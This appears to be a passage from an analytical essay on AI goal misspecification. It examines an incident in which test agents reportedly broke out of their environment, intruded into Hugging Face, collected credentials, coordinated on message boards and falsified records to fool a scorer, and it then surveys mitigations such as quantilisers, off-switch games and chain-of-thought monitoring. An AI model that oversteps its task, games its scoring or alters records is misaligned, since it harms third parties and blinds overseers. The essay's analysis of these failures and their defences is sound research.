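Much of what happened is consistent with agents pursuing a proxy beyond its intended bounds. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models could exploit particular flaws, while the agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Agents often recognised this. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another refused to take part, and a third avoided restarting or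 deleting Hugging Face's machines, but METR found that such hesitation very rarely limited what agents did.

The agents were acting on their beliefs about an imaginary scorer, so correcting the real score may not remove the incentive to cheat. Developers would also have to know what the agents think the score is.

Another reading is that the incident was mainly a badly contained test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Poor containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, and the impossible tasks help explain why they looked for another way to pass.

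It doesn't explain why so many agents continued after recognising that the attack was outside their task. A better-sealed test would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would have behaved the same way towards whatever they could still reach. OpenAI seems to accept this. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

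Some of the agents' behaviour suggests a goal wider than their own scores. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the others useful information. Others urged one agent to end its run for such an experiment while it still had a large budget. It believed it had already disqualified itself, and reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

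Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment would reduce that to zero but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. An agent that counts only its own result would refuse, because it would lose its 5% chance and gain nothing. If it counted everyone's results, it would accept, because it would give up 0.05 expected passes and the others would gain two expected passes in total. Even an agent with no chance of passing would need some reason to help the others.

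The wider goal may still have been fairly narrow. One researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may simply have treated requests on the board as instructions. Most of the help they gave one another was also with passing the test. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so it doesn't show how far their concern for one another went.

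The three readings are compatible. The best overall explanation is that agents trying to pass, and inclined to help one another, found an opening that OpenAI should have closed. We could learn more by giving similar agents a sealed copy of the same environment, either with solvable tasks or with a clear explanation of the scoring. Pursuit of a score would explain nearly everything if they stopped once they passed, but not if they kept collecting credentials.

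### What this means for premises 3 and 4

Premise 3 is that capable systems will optimise strongly, and across the world at large. The incident is good evidence of strong optimisation, since hundreds of agents kept working on the same problem for days and used methods they knew were out of bounds. They also entered another company's systems, which shows that a system can act well outside its task, but they did so to learn about a test. Russell's ocean-cleaning system is dangerous because its goal concerns the state of the whole planet, and there is no sign that these agents had such a goal.

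Premise 4 is that such systems will gain or keep the means to continue, and will resist correction. The first part has some support. Agents gathered credentials and access that they thought would be generally useful, sometimes without a clear plan for using them. This is roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, though it happened on a small scale and over a few days.

The evidence on resisting correction is more mixed. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined, agents had created false entries while testing ways to disguise their actions. When agents explained why they wanted to alter records, the reason was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But human investigators had to rely on the same records, so altering them threatens oversight in practice whatever the motive.

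The incident offers almost no support for the idea that agents pursuing a proxy will resist shutdown. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent that wanted only to pass had no reason to avoid being switched off at that point. Several agents also took risks that could end their runs early. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents decided to wait or told the others that the credentials no longer worked. But agents also obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure that day, so losing one source of access didn't make them all stop looking for others.

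There is also no evidence of an individual agent with a lasting, open-ended goal, the kind that gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown in Turner's theorem and Cohen's argument. But the project lasted longer than some of the agents in it. The agent that founded the main message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Later agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted some of its conventions. A group can therefore pursue something for longer than any member plans to, as long as new members arrive with similar tasks and can read what earlier ones left behind.

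A correction can fail even if no agent resists it. Agents had used a message board in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, fixed a security problem and switched to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents had set up new boards. The same kind of agent, facing the same kind of task, had found much the same solution again, without needing to defend the old board or even know about it.

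## Technical methods for limiting the damage of a wrong goal

When OpenAI erased its agents' message boards, it removed one result of the problem but not its cause. Relying on developers to repair wrong goals as they appear requires methods that remove the cause before a system can do irreversible harm.

Researchers have proposed methods that limit how strongly a system optimises its proxy, make the proxy more accurate, build in uncertainty about the goal, change what the system learns from a faulty score, or detect when it exploits flaws in the score. All of these still require people to measure something, but it is usually easier to measure than the true goal would be in every situation the system might reach.

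### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

The simplest limit is the KL penalty, which developers already use. Instead of training a model for the highest average reward, they train it for the highest value of

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, restate a known result about what this training would produce if it worked perfectly. The model would give each answer with a probability proportional to *p* · *e*^(*r*/λ), where *p* is the answer's probability in the starting model and *r* is its reward.

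Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. An adequate answer is worth 1 and an excellent one is worth 3, and the reward model scores both correctly. A bad answer is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 8.

| Penalty (λ) | Adequate answer | Excellent answer | Bad, overrated answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 77% | 23% | 0.3% | 1.46 |
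| 1 | 51% | 42% | 6% | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 95% | 0.14 |

With a moderate penalty, excellent answers become about four times as common and the bad one stays fairly rare. Halving the penalty again makes the bad answer dominate. The penalty works in this example only because the starting model hardly ever gave the bad answer. It offers much less protection when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because the trained model can then gain a lot of reward while barely diverging from the starting model. To choose λ, developers have to judge the true quality of at least some of the trained model's answers.

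Developers can also stop optimising when results stop improving. Neth suggests a modest version in which they pursue the best available proxy until things start to get worse, then look for a better one. He notes that Karwowski and colleagues proposed a similar "early stopping" strategy for reinforcement learning. People using Neth's version need to know whether things are getting better or worse, but not how good they are.

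Stopping optimisation early is most useful when true quality declines gradually. In Gao's experiments with reward models, true quality fell slowly after its peak, so stopping a little late would have done little harm. In Pan's traffic simulation, the harm appeared suddenly once the neural network reached a certain size, so developers watching for a gradual decline in smaller networks would have had no warning.

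A *quantiliser* limits the search itself. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to a system that maximises its score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from ordinary actions, such as the trades that careful human traders make. It ranks them by the proxy, in this case expected profit, and chooses at random from the top fraction, *q*. Suppose *q* is 1% and one ordinary trade in a million would cause a crash. Out of a million typical trades, the quantiliser chooses among the 10,000 with the highest expected profit. If the disastrous trade ranks first, a maximiser would certainly choose it, but the quantiliser has only a one in 10,000 chance of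 doing so.

A quantiliser makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the ordinary level, even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely to be safe without inspecting any of them.

*When to use quantilization*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, explains Taylor's proof that no other method gets a higher proxy score than a quantiliser under the same limit on how much more likely any answer can become. Best-of-*n*, for example, can make an answer at most *n* times as likely, so choosing the best of 100 answers gives the same protection as a quantiliser with *q* = 1%. But the quantiliser's choices average at the top 0.5% mark of ordinary answers, compared with about the top 1% mark for the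 best of 100.

Cross and colleagues see their results on catastrophic proxies as a reason to use designs such as the quantiliser, rather than rely only on training before release. But a quantiliser needs a supply of ordinary actions, and people have to know roughly how often those actions go badly wrong. They can estimate this rate for share trading, which has a long record, but doing so is difficult for a task that nobody has done before.

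The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. If a quantiliser with *q* = 1% makes three linked decisions, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as it would be under ordinary behaviour. A one-in-a-million accident could then become a certainty. The system could choose among whole plans instead, but people would then need to know how often whole plans go wrong.

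The same limit makes a quantiliser less useful. If only one ordinary research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser with *q* = 1% has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing it. Companies want AI systems that can find solutions people would almost never find, but this method makes those solutions nearly as hard to reach as disasters.

### Measures that are harder to exploit

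A search may find an answer that one reward model scores too highly by mistake. Other reward models may not make the same mistake, so developers can combine the scores of several. Wang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how much this helps. Each question has one right and one wrong answer, and every reward model's evidence for the right answer has the same average strength and the same amount of noise. The table applies their formula to reward models that are each right about 84% of the time.

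| Number of reward models | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92.1% |

Adding more reward models soon stops helping when the models tend to make the same mistakes. They are likely to do so if developers train them all on the same people's judgements.

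Wang and colleagues also propose using a small set of questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give each reward model. A reward model that tends to prefer wrong answers can get a negative weight. In experiments on visual questions and mathematics, they found that this made the system more robust to reward hacking and preserved its performance. These are favourable cases because people can check the answers. It would be harder to find a set of right answers for political advice. Neth argues more generally that even a set of proxies can miss something important if nobody can measure it.

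Another approach assumes that the proxy is flawed and prepares for the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, who assume that people know how strongly the proxy and the true reward are correlated in ordinary behaviour. Many different true rewards could have that correlation with the proxy, so Liu and colleagues train a system to do as well as possible under whichever of them would be worst for it.

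They prove that, compared with ordinary behaviour, the true reward improves by at least

*r* · *m* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(*D* − *m*²)

Here *r* is the correlation, *m* is the improvement in the proxy, and *D* is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the system has moved from ordinary behaviour. Both rewards are in units of standard deviation, their typical spread in ordinary behaviour.

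Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a system improves the proxy by 1. This requires a divergence of at least 1, and at that level the true reward improves by at least 0.8. If the same proxy improvement comes with a divergence of 2, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.2. With a divergence of 5 it is −0.4, so people could end up worse off. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the system improves the proxy while changing its normal behaviour as little as possible.

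Laidlaw's method, ORPO, also penalises chi-squared divergence, but it optimises a single fixed proxy. Liu and colleagues report that their method did better than ORPO on worst-case reward in five test environments. That comparison favours their method because it optimises worst-case reward, but they also found that its average rewards were higher and more consistent across a wide range of correlations.

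The guarantee covers only systems that stay within the range of situations and actions found in ordinary behaviour. Outside that range, the true reward could be arbitrarily low, however strong the correlation. So the method protects people by discouraging behaviour for which nobody has compared the proxy with the true goal. It also requires a good estimate of the correlation, which people can get only by measuring the true goal for some ordinary behaviour. If they overestimate the correlation, the guarantee may be false.

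### Systems that are unsure what people want

Russell and some of his colleagues prefer not to give a machine a fixed goal. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine has to learn it from what the person says and does.

This may give the machine a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, describes a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. The person can then let it continue or switch it off.

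Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the person will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is harmful, so waiting has an expected value of 6. The robot accepts the off switch because the person's decision gives it useful information about what the person wants.

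But if the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so it is better than acting only when *e* is below 40%. A robot that was 95% confident in its plan would wait only for a person who was wrong less than 5% of the time. The incentive to wait therefore weakens as the robot becomes more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

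In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth gives two reasons why such a robot might still not defer to people. First, it might not value learning. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides, but some other decision rules can lead an agent to avoid information. Second, even a robot that values learning might not be certain to learn what people actually want. For instance, a robot that believed its owner pressed the off switch mainly when tired would learn little from a press.

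A robot can also have a reason not to ask when it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, gives the example of an assistant that obtains code to delete some files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code (written for version 1.0) or modern code (written for version 2.0), and only the assistant knows which. Running legacy code on version 1.0 is worth 3, and running modern code on version 2.0 is worth 5. Running modern code on version 1.0 crashes the computer, which is worth −5.

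If the assistant always asks, users with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code has an average value of −1 for them. If it instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, these users get their files deleted when the code is compatible and can still prevent a crash when it isn't. The results for version 2.0 are the same under both policies. The assistant therefore serves the user better by sometimes acting without asking, even though both want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational.

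Garber and colleagues find that letting the assistant communicate more of what it knows never makes the expected result worse, but that limited communication can make the assistant defer less often. An AI system that is as helpful as possible may therefore not always be willing to wait for permission. If the system might have the wrong goal, people may reasonably prefer that it always ask, even if this sometimes wastes useful information.

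Rewarding a system for being switched off can give it a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the system. If being switched off is worth 9, it still has a reason to prevent shutdown, and if being switched off is worth 11, it has a reason to make people press the shutdown button. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that this difficulty is common. They show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press of a shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value.

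All these results concern idealised agents, and nobody can write the right kind of uncertainty directly into a language model. Developers would have to train it in, and the model could instead learn only to appear deferential. Assistance games also assume that people's behaviour is good evidence of what they want, but Marklund's example of Alice and her vegetables showed that behaviour can be ambiguous.

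### Changing the proxy as conditions change

People can also keep control of the goal by revising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this in the model they used to show the danger of leaving things out of a proxy. In the example of a content feed whose proxy left out diversity and community wellbeing, true utility rose from 16 to a peak of 20 and then fell to 14.1.

One solution is to forbid the system from changing anything its goal doesn't mention. If diversity and wellbeing stay at 6 each, the feed can raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each, and true utility reaches 19.5, which is very close to the best possible result. But the system would have to leave a large and partly unknown set of things unchanged, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

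The other solution is to update the proxy regularly. At any moment, some of the things people care about would benefit more than others from an extra unit of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the size of this benefit an attribute's *sensitivity*. At the start, a small amount of resources increases revenue three times as much as it increases diversity, so a proxy that includes revenue and engagement quality is useful. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and people should stop the system because true utility has reached its maximum of 20.

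Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes will improve true utility for a while, provided that the system doesn't waste resources. If people check often enough relative to how fast the system changes the world, they can make one such improvement after another. This works even better when combined with the first solution, which holds attributes outside the proxy constant. If the proxy then always includes the most and least sensitive attributes, the system eventually reaches the best possible state.

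Neth replies that people would need measurements they don't have, which is why they used a proxy. They would have to measure every attribute at some point, and measuring sensitivities would require knowing how each attribute affects true utility. They would also have to make sure the system left everything else alone, including things they couldn't measure. If they could do all this, it's not clear why they would need a proxy.

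This is a strong objection to using the proof as a practical guide, but Neth agrees that changing a proxy over time can sometimes help. People may be able to measure occasionally what they can't measure all the time. A social media company couldn't ask users about every post, for example, but every few months it could repeat Milli's survey of what they want to see and adjust its algorithm. This is useful only if the algorithm does limited damage between surveys and the company is willing to act on the results.

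### Changing what a model learns from a faulty score

Developers can sometimes accept a faulty score and try to stop the model from learning the wrong lesson from it. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that a kind of unwanted behaviour is acceptable, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, giving the model permission to cheat in this way largely kept misconduct from spreading.

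A likely explanation is that a model with permission to cheat isn't learning to break rules, because its instructions allow the cheating. Similarly, a boxer who hits an opponent within the rules isn't practising assault the way someone who gets away with hitting strangers is.

With this method, developers don't have to detect each instance of cheating, though it doesn't repair the score or stop the cheating. Developers still need to know roughly what kind of cheating their tasks reward, so that they can describe it in the instruction. The instruction may not cover a kind of misconduct that nobody anticipated.

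Developers can also train a model in ways that target a known fault. Finding effective training methods is slow, and AI systems have begun to help. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then tested Anthropic's Claude as a researcher on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Claude proposed training methods and data, tested them and used the results to guide further attempts.

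It found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. At those rates, a model that began 60 points short of its target score would end 9 points short with the automated researchers' methods and 48 points short with the human researchers' methods.

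A researcher who tries many methods and keeps the highest-scoring one is optimising for the benchmark, and could easily produce a model that does well only on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best methods on benchmarks that Claude had not used, and on Petri, a tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations designed to make it misbehave. The methods still worked, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had used to develop them.

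This is some of the best evidence for the view that developers can repair faults as they appear. It also supports Belrose's argument that safety research makes progress by testing ideas on real models. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, which let Claude try so many methods and learn which ones worked. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, and neither does harm that takes years to appear. Relying on an AI system to do this work is also risky, because a system with a wrong goal might find a method that improves the score but leaves the fault in place.

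### Catching the failures that remain

None of these methods prevents every failure, so developers also need to detect cheating. Belenky and colleagues built a small detector that costs roughly one ten-thousandth as much per record as asking a large language model to judge, but it was much less effective when it couldn't read an agent's reasoning. The large model depended less on the reasoning. With false alarms on 5% of honest attempts, the large model caught 62% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 44% when it couldn't.

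When Belenky and colleagues trained a detector on actions alone, it learned to recognise suspicious commands, such as searches for files whose names contained "check" or "verify". The cheating it missed mostly involved opening and searching files in ways that looked like ordinary work. Combining it with the detector that could read the reasoning did not help much. On a sample with 167 cases of cheating, the combination raised the number detected from 143 to 150 but added 43 false alarms.

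Even a good detector can create a lot of work for people. Suppose agents cheat in 1% of 10,000 attempts, and a detector catches 83% of the cheating but also flags 5% of honest attempts. It will flag 83 cheating attempts and 495 honest ones, so only about one alarm in seven will be real. Someone who can recognise cheating then has to examine all 578 flagged attempts. People also have to correctly label examples of cheating and honest work to train and test the detector.

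Monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. But researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in training could make this reasoning less informative, so developers have to be careful how they use it in training.

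The danger is greatest if training penalises the reasoning itself. Suppose a model cheats on two attempts at a programming task by copying the expected answer, but mentions this in its reasoning on only one of them. If an automated grader reads the reasoning and lowers the score of the attempt that mentions copying, training will favour cheating without mentioning it. The reasoning then becomes a less reliable measure of misconduct because the developers have made it a training target.

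For this reason, OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. But OpenAI found that some of its automated graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought while scoring models that it later released. It corrected the affected parts of the training and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

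Developers who hide a model's reasoning from graders give up the chance to train directly against bad intentions that the model has written down. Even without penalties, the reasoning may become less informative, because a model might learn to reason more briefly or to do more without writing anything down. OpenAI has published many of the tests it uses to track this, along with results for several of its models, so that other developers can make similar measurements.

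Readable reasoning helps only if someone acts on it in time, and OpenAI didn't act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. A better detector might have produced a clearer warning, but someone would still have had to stop the tests.
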